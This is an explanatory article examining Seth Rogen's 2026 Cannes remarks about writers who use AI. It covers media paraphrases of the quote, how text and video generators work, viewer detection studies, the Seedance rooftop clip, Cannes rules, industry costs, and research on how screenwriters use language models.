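# Seth Rogen's remarks on writers who use AI

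## What Rogen said, and what he has said before and since

Seth Rogen is a Canadian actor, screenwriter and producer. At the Cannes Film Festival in May 2026, he told the video outlet Brut that anyone whose instinct is to use artificial intelligence (AI) "and not go through that process" should not be a writer. He also dismissed the AI-made videos he sees on Instagram as stupid. Both remarks concern generative AI, software that produces new text, images, sound or video from patterns in large amounts of existing work. Film sites and newspapers from Los Angeles to Karachi repeated the line about writers, usually in a harsher form than he used.

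Rogen has written for the screen for most of his life, nearly always with his friend Evan Goldberg. The two wrote the teen comedy *Superbad* (2007) and created *The Studio*, an Apple TV+ satire in which Rogen plays a nervous man suddenly put in charge of a Hollywood studio. Esquire Singapore's *Seth Rogen is the Boss Now* (2025) counts 13 Emmy wins for the series, including the award for comedy writing.

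### The interview at Cannes

Rogen was in Cannes to promote *Tangles*, an animated film that premiered there on May 14. His wife, Lauren Miller Rogen, and the author Sarah Leavitt sat beside him during the interview, which Brut (2026) says was conducted by its journalist Camille Guinevere Smith. The film adapts Leavitt's 2010 graphic memoir. Its heroine, also named Sarah, is an artist and activist in 1990s San Francisco who returns to the conservative small town she came from when Alzheimer's disease begins to erase her mother's personality.

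The Rogens, who are among the producers, have personal reasons to care about the story. Miller Rogen's mother, Adele, had early-onset Alzheimer's from age 55, and the couple founded the Alzheimer's charity Hilarity for Charity in 2012. Jack Smart's *Seth Rogen Says Screenwriters Who Use AI Should 'Go Do Something Else'* (2026), an article for People magazine, gives these details and dates Brut's video to the day of the premiere.

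Rogen was promoting *Tangles*, a hand-drawn film, and emphasized in the interview that "every frame has a human touch to it". Part of the film's appeal is the absence of AI, which made it easy for him to take a hard line when asked about it, though that doesn't make him wrong or insincere.

TheWrap's *Seth Rogen Blasts 'Stupid Dog S–t' AI Films* (2026) quotes Rogen's answer, which began, "I don't understand what it's supposed to do." He said that whenever he sees a video on Instagram with a line like "Hollywood is cooked" (slang for finished), the clip is "the most stupid dog s–t" he has ever come across. Of writers whose instinct is to use AI and skip the process, he said, "You shouldn't be a writer. Because you're not writing." He told them, "Go do something else." He added that "a tool that makes me write less" does not appeal to him "because I like writing."

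Rogen's insult about videos applied only to clips that he sees on one social network, posted with a boast. The people who post them want to provoke people in the film business, and the clips show little about what a patient film-maker could do with the same software. Rogen didn't name any AI-made film, but TheWrap described his target as "AI Films" in its headline.

Rogen's sentence about writers sets two conditions, that a person's instinct is to use AI and that the person does not go through the process. Someone who asks a chatbot how a coroner's office works and then writes every scene alone might meet the first condition but plainly does not meet the second. The word "instinct" narrows the sentence further, since it suggests that the person turns to AI first. At one point Rogen left AI out and said, "if you don't want to go through the process, you shouldn't be a writer," which could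 also apply to someone who hires a ghostwriter.

TheWrap printed "Because you're not writing." Smart heard "'Cause then you're not writing", and The Express Tribune's *Seth Rogen says writers relying on AI 'shouldn't be writers'* (2026) also includes "then". That word makes "not writing" a description of what happens when somebody skips the process, and without it a reader can more easily take the phrase as a judgment on everybody who uses the software.

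There is still a case for the broader reading. Rogen opened by saying he could not see what AI was for, and he closed by describing it as a tool for writing less. If he thinks that is all it does, then both halves of the conditional mean the same thing to him, because using AI is skipping the work. On that view he had no need to make an exception for careful users, because he did not believe there were any. It seems likely that he had not thought much about such people when he gave the answer, though he mentioned some a month later, when he had longer to talk.

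### How the remark traveled

Brut was the first to shorten the remark. Its caption puts "If your instinct is to use A.I., you shouldn't be a writer" in quotation marks but omits the words about the process, which were the more important half of his condition. TheWrap's headline went further and applied the verdict to "Anyone Who Uses It". Dawn's *If your instinct is to use AI* (2026), from Pakistan, opened with much the same reading, but added a "maybe" and quoted him more fully further down.

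The oddest paraphrase is in Smart's article. Smart quotes Rogen's condition in full but also writes that, in Rogen's view, a screenwriter "using the technology to assist in the process" is not writing. Rogen was describing people who *don't* go through the process, and someone who gets help with it still seems to be going through it. The Express Tribune's phrase "relying on AI" is closer to his meaning.

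One good writer who uses AI for something would be enough to disprove the headline, but disproving what Rogen said would require someone who skipped the process and still counts as having written. Such a person is much harder to find, and whether anyone qualifies depends a great deal on what "the process" includes.

Rogen never defined the creative process. Leavitt, who teaches creative writing, came closest to a definition when she defended the process as "figuring it out", which had taken ten years for *Tangles*.

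Miller Rogen made a different argument, about where a program's material comes from. "It's only what's fed into it", she said in Smart's account, adding that she did not know how anyone could feed in what the family had been through. The Express Tribune also quotes her as saying "It's using a computer." Her first point is roughly right as a description of the software, though people can feed in a good deal. A published memoir may well end up among the texts a company uses to build its system, and a writer can type private memories into a chatbot. But the writer first has to put the experience into words, which is largely what a memoirist does.

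### An earlier joke at the studio's expense

AI had been a concern for American screenwriters since the strike of May 2023, when Rogen commented on the dispute to IndieWire. The settlement that autumn limited how studios may use it. Before Cannes, his best-known treatment of the subject was "Casting", a comic 2025 episode of *The Studio*. His character, Matt Remick, is preparing a film about the Kool-Aid mascot, and he and his staff agonize over whether their choice of actors will look racist. When they present the film to a crowd, the crowd turns on Remick because the studio plans to use AI for the animation.

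Remick is written as a fool, and a sitcom plot isn't a statement of its writers' views. But the joke only works if viewers find the crowd's anger instantly believable, so Rogen and his co-writers must have expected that they would. The joke is about a studio that wants to save money on animators, not about writers who choose to use AI, whom Rogen criticized at Cannes. A person can object to an employer replacing people who wanted to do the work without objecting to workers who hand it over themselves, or the reverse.

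### The longer conversation in June

Rogen returned to the subject on June 13, 2026, a month after Cannes, in a New York Times podcast episode, *Seth Rogen Knows the Secret to Marriage*. This time he conceded that AI may be useful to visual effects artists. He also said he knows writers who talk their ideas through with ChatGPT, and that he could understand the temptation for someone who works alone.

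That last concession is notable because Rogen has had Goldberg to talk to since before either of them had a career. For decades, a friend has given him much of what a lonely writer might want from a chatbot, such as a plot idea, a reaction to a joke, or a check on whether something makes sense. He still considered a chatbot a poor substitute, and told Lulu Garcia-Navarro of The New York Times that he would put even the worst person you know ahead of an "artificial intelligence program".

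He also said that technology is not what stands in a writer's way, which is a better argument than anything in the Cannes clip. A new camera can capture a shot that was impossible before, and effects software can show things that a small production could never build. Screenwriting has no obvious equivalent. Anyone with a laptop already has the equipment, and most people get stuck because they don't know what happens next, or know but can't make it work. If that is right, producing pages faster doesn't solve their problem. But some of Rogen's acquaintances consult ChatGPT because they don't know what happens next, which weakens the argument.

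Rogen also wasn't claiming that writers have it easy. mxdwn's *Seth Rogen Claims 'Superbad' 'Would Never Happen Today'* (2026) quotes him from the same interview as saying that his breakthrough film would not happen now "in a hundred million years". He doesn't seem to expect software to fix whatever he thinks has gone wrong since 2007.

In May Rogen could not see what AI was supposed to do, but in June he could name a couple of things. He had taken back a good part of his Cannes remark if it is read as it was in TheWrap's headline, but on a narrower reading there is no contradiction, since a writer who talks over an idea with a chatbot and then goes off to write the script has gone through the process.

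### What the software does

At Cannes, Rogen went from discussing Instagram videos to discussing screenwriters within a couple of sentences, as if video generators and text generators, which work differently, were the same kind of software.

The kind that matters to a writer is the language model, a generative AI system that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. ChatGPT runs on one. The program first cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given all the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every token that could follow. After the scene heading "INT. KITCHEN –" the tokens for "NIGHT" and "DAY" will get high probabilities and "GIRAFFE" a tiny one. The program picks a token, usually with some randomness so that the same request can produce different answers, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation with the longer text. In symbols, the probability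 of a whole passage of n tokens is a product:

P(w₁, w₂, …, wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

where the upright bar means "given". A page of dialogue comes out of hundreds of these steps in a row.

The probabilities come from training. A company collects an enormous amount of text and has the model predict each next token. After each batch of predictions, an automatic procedure adjusts the model's billions of internal numbers to make the right tokens a little more probable. The resulting model can continue a text but is not much use as an assistant. So the company trains it further, on examples of good answers and on ratings of its own answers, until it responds sensibly to requests such as "give me ten ways this heist could go wrong".

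People have to read and compare the results to judge how well a model writes. Knowing that it works by guessing the next word isn't enough to conclude that it can only produce the obvious. To predict the next line of a good mystery, for example, a model has to keep track of which characters know what.

The same model can brainstorm, answer questions about police ranks, criticize a scene or write the scene, depending only on what the user types, so "using AI" covers very different conduct. People usually call text AI-generated when the model composed it, and AI-assisted when a person composed it and used a model for ideas, research or comments. Rogen's complaint about people who are "not writing" fits AI-generated text much better than AI-assisted text.

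A text-to-video model turns a written description, sometimes with reference images, into a video clip. Many of these systems use diffusion. During training, the developer adds random visual noise, like the snow on an old television, to existing clips that have descriptions. The model learns to estimate the noise so that a program can subtract it. To make a new clip, the program starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time, using the user's description to guide each step. The model processes many frames together because a face generated separately in each frame would flicker and change.

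The person who types the description chooses what to ask for, which result to keep and how to edit it. The model fills in everything the description leaves open, including where a hand goes and how the light falls. In hand-drawn animation like that of *Tangles*, people decided these details frame by frame, which is presumably what Rogen meant by a human touch.

A bad AI-generated clip on Instagram is weak evidence about what a language model can do for a script, because video generators and language models have different training material and different faults. A person may even have written the clip's script, or it may have had almost no script.

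### What there is to skip

Writing a feature film, the process people are accused of skipping, usually involves five stages, though writers constantly return to earlier stages and some refuse to outline at all.

A screenplay starts with an idea, which the writer often condenses into a logline, one or two sentences that give the main character, the aim and the obstacle. The writer then outlines the story scene by scene. Some writers expand the outline into a treatment, a prose version of the film that can run to many pages and that a studio may pay for separately. The writer then produces a draft with scene headings, action and dialogue. It is typically 90 to 120 pages long, based on the old rule of thumb that a page fills about a minute of screen time.

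The first person to read a script at a studio or agency may be a junior reader who writes coverage, a short report with a summary, an assessment and a recommendation. If the project stays alive, the writer gets notes, or comments from a producer, an executive or a colleague. Michigan Public's *Seth Rogen lands the 'tragic job' of studio executive* (2025) says executives decide which projects go ahead and give notes that are supposed to help. Rogen and Goldberg have received many such notes. In the Television Academy's *Inside The Studio*, Goldberg recalls an early session in which an executive put his head in his hands and spoke of a "fear that my job is to ruin them", meaning the movies he loved. Rogen and Goldberg later built *The Studio* around that line.

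The fifth stage is the rewrite. The writer works out which notes to follow, which to resist, and which are wrong but point to a real problem a few scenes earlier. The writer then sends out the new draft and gets more notes, and this can go on for years.

Rogen's phrase "a tool that makes me write less" fits well with having a language model write the draft, but it fits some other uses badly. A writer who asks a model for notes on a finished draft may spend three more weeks rewriting, and so write more. Talking an idea through with a model leaves the amount of writing about the same. It is also unclear how much of the process a writer can hand over and still count as having gone through it. Someone who lets a model produce a rough draft and then rewrites every line has done a great deal of the last of these stages and almost none of the third. People who like Rogen's remark are most likely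 to disagree with each other about that case, which his words don't settle.

### The claims inside the remark

Rogen's statements from May and June, with Miller Rogen's addition, contain several claims that can be true or false independently of one another:

1. **AI-made video is bad.** He said this of clips he had seen by May 2026. It is a judgment about quality at a particular date, and better software or more skillful users could make it out of date.
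2. **A person who uses AI to skip the process is not writing.** This is partly a question of what the word "writing" means and partly one of fact, since it depends on which stages people really hand over.
3. **Such a person should not be a writer.** This needs more than the second claim. Someone may be "not writing" on a given afternoon, or on a job taken for the money, and still have every business being a writer.
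4. **AI has nothing to offer a writer.** In May he said only that he could not see what it was supposed to do. Experiments can test the stronger claim by comparing the ideas, notes and drafts of models with those of people. So can his June preference for the worst person you know, at least if somebody is willing to play the part.
5. **A model has only what people feed into it.** Miller Rogen's point is close to true of how the software works. What remains open is whether the lack shows on the page.
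6. **Technology is not what stands in a writer's way.** If this holds, even a very capable model would do little for most writers. It would be wrong if writers with access to one finished scripts, or improved them, when they otherwise would not have.

Rogen's remaining reason, that he likes writing, needs no test. It is a good reason for him not to use AI, but it doesn't apply to a writer who hates first drafts and loves rewriting.

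## Whether AI-generated video is as bad as he says

The clips that Rogen complained about belong to an internet genre in which an enthusiast posts a few seconds of video that resembles an expensive film and announces that the industry is finished. Know Your Meme's *Hollywood Is Done For / AI-Generated Hollywood* traces the genre back at least to the spring of 2023, when two AI-made videos in the style of Hollywood films went viral. BOOM's *Hollywood Is Not Cooked. You Are*, an essay from an Indian fact-checking outlet, describes typical clips from early 2026, with heroes in epic battles, Kanye West singing in Mandarin and Will Smith fighting a spaghetti monster. Its writer thought the clips looked "really good" but still called them "high-quality slop".

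Rogen's insult combined two separate judgments, one about how real a clip looks and one about how good its content is. A clip can pass for filmed footage and be worthless as a story, and a crude one can tell a good joke. The caption "Hollywood is cooked" adds a claim about business, which could be true even if every clip were dreadful, because a studio can save a lot of money on things audiences hardly notice.

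### How a person and a model make a clip

The user writes a prompt describing the shot and can often attach reference material. *Seedance 2.0* (2026) describes a text-to-video model from ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, that accepts up to nine images, three video clips and three audio clips along with the text. The user can set a character's face with a photograph, and the character's movements or the camera's path with a video.

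The prompt "A tired man opens a door" could produce many different men, doors and kinds of tiredness. A director who dislikes the result can ask the actor to do it again and sigh less. A user of the software can rewrite the prompt, but the new shot may lose whatever was good about the old one. The user can also try an editing function, but it may change other parts of the picture.

Removing the noise step by step takes a lot of computing, because a few seconds of video contain millions of pixels, and many systems do it on a compressed version. Sarfraz, Karim and Kim (2025), in *Synthetic Realities*, describe one model, LTX-Video, that shrinks the data by a factor of 192. To keep the picture close to the prompt, many generators estimate the noise twice at each step, once with the prompt and once without it, and exaggerate the difference:

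noise to remove = estimate without prompt + s × (estimate with prompt − estimate without prompt)

If s is 1, the formula gives the ordinary estimate made with the prompt. A larger s makes the clip follow the prompt more closely, but a very large s tends to make it garish. At the end, another part of the system expands the compressed result into frames.

A video model compares the parts of a clip with one another while generating it, but it keeps no list of the objects in the scene, and objects sometimes vanish when something passes in front of them. ETCentric's *Runway Gen-4.5 Video Debuts at No. 1 on Video Arena Chart* reports that a leading model of late 2025 may have this fault and may also show effects before their causes, such as a door opening before anyone touches the handle.

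Comparing everything with everything also means that a clip twice as long needs about four times as many comparisons, which helps to explain why clips are short. Seedance 2.0 makes between 4 and 15 seconds at a time, which is longer than most shots in a modern Hollywood film. The harder problem is matching one clip to the next. At 15 seconds apiece, a 90-minute film needs at least 360 clips, and details such as the buttons on the hero's coat have to match in all of them.

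People deal with this by doing much of the work before the model animates anything. In Higgsfield's *How to make a cinematic AI short film with Seedance 4K* (2026), a guide from a company that sells access to video models, the film-makers first settle the look of every character, location and prop in still images. According to the guide, the films that hold up were "never one clever prompt". After the model generates the clips, someone still has to choose among them and edit them together.

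### Which faults the software has outgrown

Some of the old faults have shrunk fast. In a ByteDance test that rated clips from 1 to 5, 47% of the clips Seedance 1.5 made from text alone scored at least 3 for motion. For Seedance 2.0, which came out about two months later, 98% did, and the share scoring 4 or more rose from about 1% to 67%. ByteDance designed the test and sells Seedance, so the exact numbers deserve some suspicion. But in April 2026 Seedance 2.0 also ranked first on Arena, an independent site where visitors compare two anonymous clips and vote for the better one. Its lead of 79 points over the second-placed model implies, on the usual formula for such ratings, that it would win about 61% of votes between the two.

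Sound has improved as well. Early generators made silent clips, so users had to add speech and effects afterwards. *Seedance 1.5 pro* (2025) presents a model that generates picture and sound together so that lip movements match the words. In April 2026 ByteDance still admitted to distorted audio, lip-sync errors when several people speak, and trouble keeping several characters consistent. Control also lagged behind appearance, with only about half of the clips made from text scoring 4 or more for following the prompt.

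The tools have improved since then. The original release produced video no sharper than 720p, a modest high-definition standard, and by July Higgsfield was teaching people to use a 4K version. In a second guide, Higgsfield says that faces and lip movements that warp at 1080p stay stable at 4K. Jodi Jones Studio, which teaches AI film-making, now gives its students prompts for a successor, Seedance 2.5. ByteDance's April list of faults therefore probably overstates the faults of the best tools in December 2026. Routinely giving people six fingers is a fault of older software.

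### The fight on the rooftop

On February 10, 2026, the Irish film-maker Ruairi Robinson posted a 15-second clip in which likenesses of Tom Cruise and Brad Pitt fight on a ruined rooftop at dusk. "This was a 2 line prompt in seedance 2," he wrote, and joked at the expense of the "hollywood is cooked guys". Others used the phrase without irony. Calfkicker (2026) reproduces a repost from the next day captioned "Hollywood is cooked" with a flame emoji.

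Rhett Reese, who wrote the *Deadpool* films, replied to Robinson, "It's likely over for us." He predicted that one person at a computer would very soon be able to create a movie, TVBEurope reported. He told The New York Times that the clip had sent a "cold shiver" up his spine (*Why an A.I. Video of Tom Cruise Battling Brad Pitt Spooked Hollywood*, 2026). Heather Anne Campbell, a writer on the animated series *Rick and Morty*, had seen many Seedance clips that week and told the same newspaper, "I haven't seen anything good yet."

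Reese and Campbell don't really contradict each other, because he was talking about where the technology was going and she was talking about what she had seen. Her complaint is close to Rogen's, and it seems a fair review of the rooftop fight. The clip shows two men hitting each other for 15 seconds. Its appeal comes almost entirely from their resemblance to Cruise and Pitt, and depends on the fame those actors earned in their careers.

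How much of the clip came from Seedance itself is also in dispute. Aron Peterson, a software developer who has worked in visual effects, said he had found green-screen footage on Seedance's website of two stuntmen performing the same fight. He suspected that the real input was two lines of text, footage of the stuntmen from several angles and pictures of the actors' faces (Kotaku, 2026). If so, the stuntmen supplied the choreography, a camera crew produced at least some of the shaky camera movement, and an editor joined the shots. The model would have added the faces, the clothes, the rooftop and the light.

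Peterson made a side-by-side video of the two fights, and The A.V. Club's *Great job, Internet!* found it persuasive, though the site could not find the green-screen footage on Seedance's pages. A match in choreography is strong evidence that the two videos are connected, but it doesn't by itself show which came first, since Seedance can also replace the people and background in a finished clip. Peterson also noticed that none of the punches land, as in a fight between careful stuntmen, and argued that there would be no reason for punches to miss in a purely generated fight. This is weaker evidence, because a model trained on filmed fights would have learned from punches that miss.

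On present evidence, Peterson is probably right that the clip was based in some way on a filmed performance. That casts more doubt on the boast about two lines of text than on Seedance's abilities, because an effects company would have needed a good deal of time and money to put two stars' faces on a pair of stuntmen and build a city around them.

### What viewers can and cannot tell

Blind tests are a better way to judge whether AI video looks real than one disputed clip. People watch unlabeled clips, some filmed and some generated, and say which is which. Someone who guesses will be right about half the time.

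Sarfraz and colleagues showed 36 silent clips, half of them real, to 87 people with no professional background in video, and the viewers were right 60% of the time. They recognized only 43% of the clips that Google's Veo 3 had made from text alone as AI-generated, but 79% of those that started from a still image. The researchers used a different and apparently weaker model for the second group, so the gap doesn't show that starting from a still makes a clip less convincing. They also picked the best of several attempts for each clip, as a film-maker would.

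The video company Runway avoided that kind of selection in a larger test of its own model in January 2026. For Runway's *The Turing Reel*, 1,043 people each judged whether 20 five-second clips were real or generated. Runway made each generated clip only once, starting from the first frame of a real video. The viewers were right 57.1% of the time. Runway emphasized that over 90% of them failed to get at least 15 right, but with so few clips, a person who can spot the difference 65% of the time would also fail about three times in four. If everyone had guessed, about 22 people would have got at least 15 right. In fact, 99 did, so some viewers could clearly detect a difference.

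The largest of these tests comes from *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* (2026), in which reviewers made 48,114 judgments on clips from nine sources of AI video, with the option to answer "uncertain". They identified 60.3% of the generated clips, though the rate varied widely between sources, and wrongly called real footage generated in 22.8% of cases. Viewers in the study by Sarfraz and colleagues made this mistake more often, with about a third of the real clips.

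So by 2026 ordinary viewers could tell short AI clips from filmed ones only a little better than chance. If Rogen meant that the clips look fake, he was wrong about the better ones. But AI clips were easier to spot when they showed what matters most to a dramatist. Viewers in Runway's test did best on clips of people, at 58% to 65%, and were right less than half the time on animals and architecture. In the study by Sarfraz and colleagues, Veo 3's film-like scenes were easier to spot than its other clips. The tests also didn't show whether viewers would believe in an AI-generated character for more than a few seconds, once the character had to act for a reason.

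Arena's voters compare AI clips only with each other, not with scenes from good films, so their votes don't fill that gap. The better evidence on storytelling comes from people who have watched longer work.

### Longer films

In April 2026, a few weeks before Rogen arrived, Cannes hosted the World AI Film Festival, a separate event that drew about 5,000 submissions. Robert Booth (2026), in *Cannes AI film festival raises eyebrows*, reported that there were few laughs and that the directors tended to care more about skin tones and sharp shadows than about the story. There were so many lifelike animals doing human things that one film-maker proposed a rule, "no pigs on golf carts". The organizers dropped one shortlisted short film because its leads looked too much like Wallace and Gromit.

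Booth also found some films that worked. Dario Cirrincione, a 22-year-old director, made a short that uses a weakness of AI video, its uncanny, disconnected look, to suggest what dementia might feel like. Booth called it poignant. Its subject is close to that of *Tangles*, the hand-drawn film about Alzheimer's that Rogen was promoting when he said he couldn't see what AI was supposed to do. Cirrincione had the idea before he generated anything. He said the AI sequence cost him €500, compared with about €20,000 for conventional effects.

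Steven Soderbergh, a much more experienced director, did worse with the same kind of tool. His documentary *John Lennon: The Last Interview*, which also premiered at Cannes in May, is built around a radio interview that Lennon and Yoko Ono gave hours before Lennon was murdered in 1980. Soderbergh could illustrate most of the interview with photographs and archive footage, but not the passages where the couple turn philosophical. According to *Steven Soderbergh uses AI in docu about John Lennon at Cannes*, he ran short of time and money and accepted an offer to use Meta's software. The AI images fill about a tenth of the film, a little under ten minutes, and none of them recreates Lennon.

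Most critics at Cannes disliked those minutes. Screen Daily's *Uneven Cannes Special Screening* (2026) praises the poignancy of the couple's words but complains of "egregious AI-created visual ugliness". On RogerEbert.com, the review *John Lennon* mentions a baby walking through a misty hallway and a caveman winking by a fire, and calls AI art of this kind almost always "bogus and wrong". Anna Smith gave the film three stars in Rolling Stone UK and thought the AI sequences let it down. Other reviews were warmer, including The Playlist's *‘John Lennon, The Last Interview’ Review*, which found the documentary a moving portrait.

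These critics knew which images came from AI, and many had read about the uproar beforehand, so their reviews are not blind tests. But a winking caveman would be a poor accompaniment to John Lennon's thoughts even if animators had spent a year on him. The software could produce the picture Soderbergh asked for, but the film didn't need it. The reviews are good evidence for Rogen's taste but weaker evidence that the tool was at fault.

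The two films suggest that the person's idea matters more than the polish, which is roughly what one would expect of any film technique. They also make it hard to defend the claim that AI video is always bad, since one good short refutes it. Rogen's remark is much more accurate as a description of the AI video most people see on their phones.

### The rule that Cannes may not have

News reports disagree about whether the main festival permits AI. Francesca Halliwell, reporting for Reuters on opening day, wrote that Cannes does not allow generative AI in competition, and Booth had described a ban in April. But an Associated Press report in Newsday (2026) said the festival was issuing no decree against AI in its selections, at least for now.

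The written rules support the Associated Press's account. Festival de Cannes' *2026 Regulations* (2025) has 14 articles on feature films, covering premieres, subtitles, prizes and customs costs, and none of them mentions AI. But the festival has sole discretion over what it selects, so it can reject an AI film without a rule against it. It can also decide any case the regulations don't cover.

The reports of a ban seem to come from an April 9 speech in which the festival's president, Iris Knobloch, said Cannes defended creative freedom "only for human beings" and that a movie was more than "a patchwork of data". Minutes later, the festival announced Soderbergh's documentary. Film Comment's *Cannes 2026* (2026) explains the apparent contradiction by distinguishing using AI as a tool from having it generate the story. That distinction would matter a great deal to writers, but it isn't in the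 regulations.

Cannes gave Soderbergh's film, which has several minutes of AI imagery, a place in its Official Selection. The film was a special screening and could not win the Palme d'Or, the festival's top prize, but the regulations include special screenings in the Official Selection along with the competition. The festival had also signed a sponsorship deal with Meta, although its artistic director, Thierry Frémaux, suggested that films might one day carry labels saying "made without artificial intelligence", as RTÉ's *Cannes Film Festival opens, grappling with AI and Hollywood* (2026) reported.

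### Whether the business should worry

Films that used AI were, however, on offer at the Cannes film market, where producers look for money and distributors. Film Stories' *Cannes 2026 and the unanswered question about AI in cinema* (2026) describes three of them. Doug Liman's thriller *Bitcoin: Killing Satoshi* uses AI for lighting and backdrops, and its makers put the cost at $70 million instead of $300 million. The fantasy *Hell Grind* cost $500,000, and a co-founder of Higgsfield, whose platform generated it, said it would otherwise have cost $50 million. The third was *Critterz*, a family animation from writers of *Paddington in Peru*.

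The people claiming those savings have something to sell. Hardly anyone would have spent $300 million on a thriller about Bitcoin, so the realistic comparison is with a smaller film or none. Jon Erwin's account of his biblical series for Amazon, *The Old Stories: Moses*, is easier to believe. He told a reporter for TheWrap's *AI Surprise in Cannes* (2026) that AI had halved the time and the budget, and that the first episode took three months instead of six. The series stars Ben Kingsley, so the saving didn't come from doing without actors altogether.

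Seedance 2.0 immediately threatened another part of the business, the studios' ownership of their characters. Within days of the rooftop clip, the head of the Motion Picture Association, the studios' trade group, called on ByteDance to "immediately cease its infringing activity". Disney sent a legal demand accusing ByteDance of supplying Seedance with a "pirated library" of its characters. ByteDance replied that it respected intellectual property and was strengthening its safeguards. Disney objected only to AI clips that it hadn't licensed. In 2025, it had agreed to let users of OpenAI's video generator, Sora, make clips of its characters under a $1 billion deal. OpenAI shut Sora down in the spring of 2026.

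Audrey Schomer (2026), in *Generative AI in Music, Film & TV*, an industry report from March, concluded that AI video had not meaningfully displaced movies and shows, whereas AI songs were already competing for listeners. The likelier danger, as Erwin's schedule suggests, is that studios will keep making films with stars and scripts but hire fewer people for less time to build, light and shoot them. The software can make that possible even if its clips are as stupid as Rogen thinks. Reese also feared that AI would take over writing. "It would be cheaper to have A.I. write a screenplay," he told The New York Times, than to have him write one, though that would be a job for a language model rather than a video generator.

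## What writers hand to AI, and whether what remains is writing

Whether Rogen's "you're not writing" describes many people depends on what writers use a language model to do. By 2026, several groups of researchers had asked writers about this.

### What writers say they use it for

The largest survey is *A.I. and the Writing Profession* (2025), run by the ghostwriting agency Gotham Ghostwriters with the author Josh Bernoff. It covered 1,190 writing professionals and, separately, 291 fiction authors. Of the professionals, 61% used AI at least sometimes and 26% used it every day. Among those who used AI, 71% sometimes used it in place of a web search, 68% brainstormed with it, and 68% asked it for words or phrases. Fewer had it make outlines (58%) or look for flaws and inconsistencies in their text (51%).

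About 63% of the AI users also had a model produce text that they then edited, or about 38% of all the professionals. Only 7% of the AI users published AI text without significant editing.

Most of the respondents work in a different trade from Rogen's. Content marketing writers, journalists and ghostwriters were among the biggest groups. Fewer than 50 were primarily screenwriters, too few for the agency to report their answers separately. The sample also isn't random, because sponsors circulated the questionnaire, and people with strong feelings about AI had more reason than others to fill it in.

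Novelists, whose work is closer to screenwriting, used AI less. IBPA's *What's really happening with AI and writers*, an article for independent publishers, reports Bernoff's finding that 42% of fiction authors and 58% of nonfiction authors used AI. The University of Cambridge's *Half of UK novelists believe AI is likely to replace their work* reports that a third of British novelists used it in their writing process, mainly for "non-creative" tasks such as searching for information.

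AI use among writers is probably higher now. YouGov's *Who uses AI to write?* (2026) reports that the share of Americans who never use AI to write fell from 60% to 51% in about a year, while the share who do so at least weekly rose from 12% to 17%. Gotham Ghostwriters has a new questionnaire out, the *AI and the Writing Profession Survey 2026* (2026), and plans to publish the results early in 2027.

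The best evidence on screenwriters comes from interviews. *Understanding Screenwriters’ Practices, Attitudes, and Future Expectations in Human-AI Co-Creation* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2025), a paper for the CHI conference on human-computer interaction, reports interviews with 23 people trained in screenwriting. Eight were professionals and the rest were students or enthusiasts, with an average age of 25. Eighteen had used AI on scripts, and they described where they had used it and whether they liked the results.

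| Stage of the script | Used AI | Satisfied |
|---|---|---|
| Goal and idea | 8 | 8 |
| Synopsis and outline | 3 | 1 |
| Character | 5 | 3 |
| Structure and plot | 12 | 2 |
| Dialogue | 6 | 0 |
| Screenplay text | 9 | 1 |

Half of the users had asked a model for screenplay text, so the practice Rogen condemned isn't rare, but nearly all who did disliked the result. One said the model did 10% to 20% of the work and they had to do the rest by hand. Everyone who asked for ideas was satisfied, perhaps because a bad idea takes only a few seconds to reject. The models these people tried are now at least about two years old, so their complaints are probably more out of date than the uses they described.

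The team behind the British production *RENO* had a similar experience. *Redefining roles*, a case study of the production, describes how they first embraced generative AI to drive the creative work but came to value it for narrower jobs.

*How Do Human Creators Embrace Human-AI Co-Creation?* (Tang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a later study with the same lead researcher, is the most relevant to Rogen's remarks. In it, 19 professional screenwriters had two weeks to write a five-minute script with a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The writers logged every exchange and afterwards explained what they had been trying to do. Eleven of them already used AI for scripts at least once a week.

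One of these regular users, a 29-year-old woman with five years' experience, said that she used to think about a new script by herself first, but "now I seem to skip this step" and go directly to the AI. When the model took her script in another direction, though, she returned it to her original setting. She said a screenwriter's most important responsibility was to complete the script, and that she could not let AI "dictate the direction". She has almost exactly the instinct Rogen described but, by her own account, still goes through the writing process.

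### Why drafting might matter

Leavitt made the argument behind Rogen's remark better than he did. According to Smart, Leavitt said she and her colleagues tell their students, "One of the things AI can't do is go through the creative process." In her view, a student who writes is doing something besides making a finished product.

Her argument depends on a writer not knowing the whole story in advance. A writer may have outlined only that a daughter tells her father she is leaving home. To write the scene, the writer has to decide who speaks first, what the father is doing with his hands and whether he is surprised. Halfway down the page, the writer may realize that the father has known for weeks, which makes the daughter's secrecy in the previous three scenes pointless and changes the story. If a model writes the scene, it fills in these details plausibly, so the writer doesn't have to decide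 them and may never discover that the father knew.

Research on composition supports much of this. Linda Flower, a scholar of rhetoric, and John Hayes, a psychologist, had people say aloud what they were thinking while they wrote. In *A Cognitive Process Theory of Writing* (1981), they divided the work into planning, translating (putting ideas into words) and reviewing. They found that writers moved back and forth among all three and changed their goals because of what they learned by writing. Earlier accounts had often treated writing as a series of stages, with the plan complete before the prose began. If Flower and Hayes are right, a writer who hands over the job of putting a story into words also hands over some of the planning, because part of the planning happens during the writing.

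Later researchers found that people differ in how much they discover this way. Carl Bereiter and Marlene Scardamalia argued in *The Psychology of Written Composition* (1987) that beginners mostly write down what they already know, roughly as it comes to mind, while experts rework their ideas as they struggle to express them. The psychologist David Galbraith measured discovery more directly by having students list their ideas on a topic before and after writing about it. In an experiment published in 1992, some students came up with more new ideas when they wrote an essay, and others when they only made notes. That fits the old division among screenwriters between those who outline everything and those who hate outlining.

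Drafting is one way of finding the story, and for some writers it isn't the best one. In Flower and Hayes's account, reviewing can also change the plan, and a person who reads a model's draft critically is reviewing. In the two-week study, Tang and colleagues describe a writer who had the idea of killing off a character but didn't know why. After reading the model's comment that such an ending would more easily leave a sense of regret, the writer concluded that regret had been the aim from the start. The writer seems to have figured this out through conversation rather than drafting, though the model may have supplied a plausible motive that the writer then adopted, as can also happen with a friend's remark.

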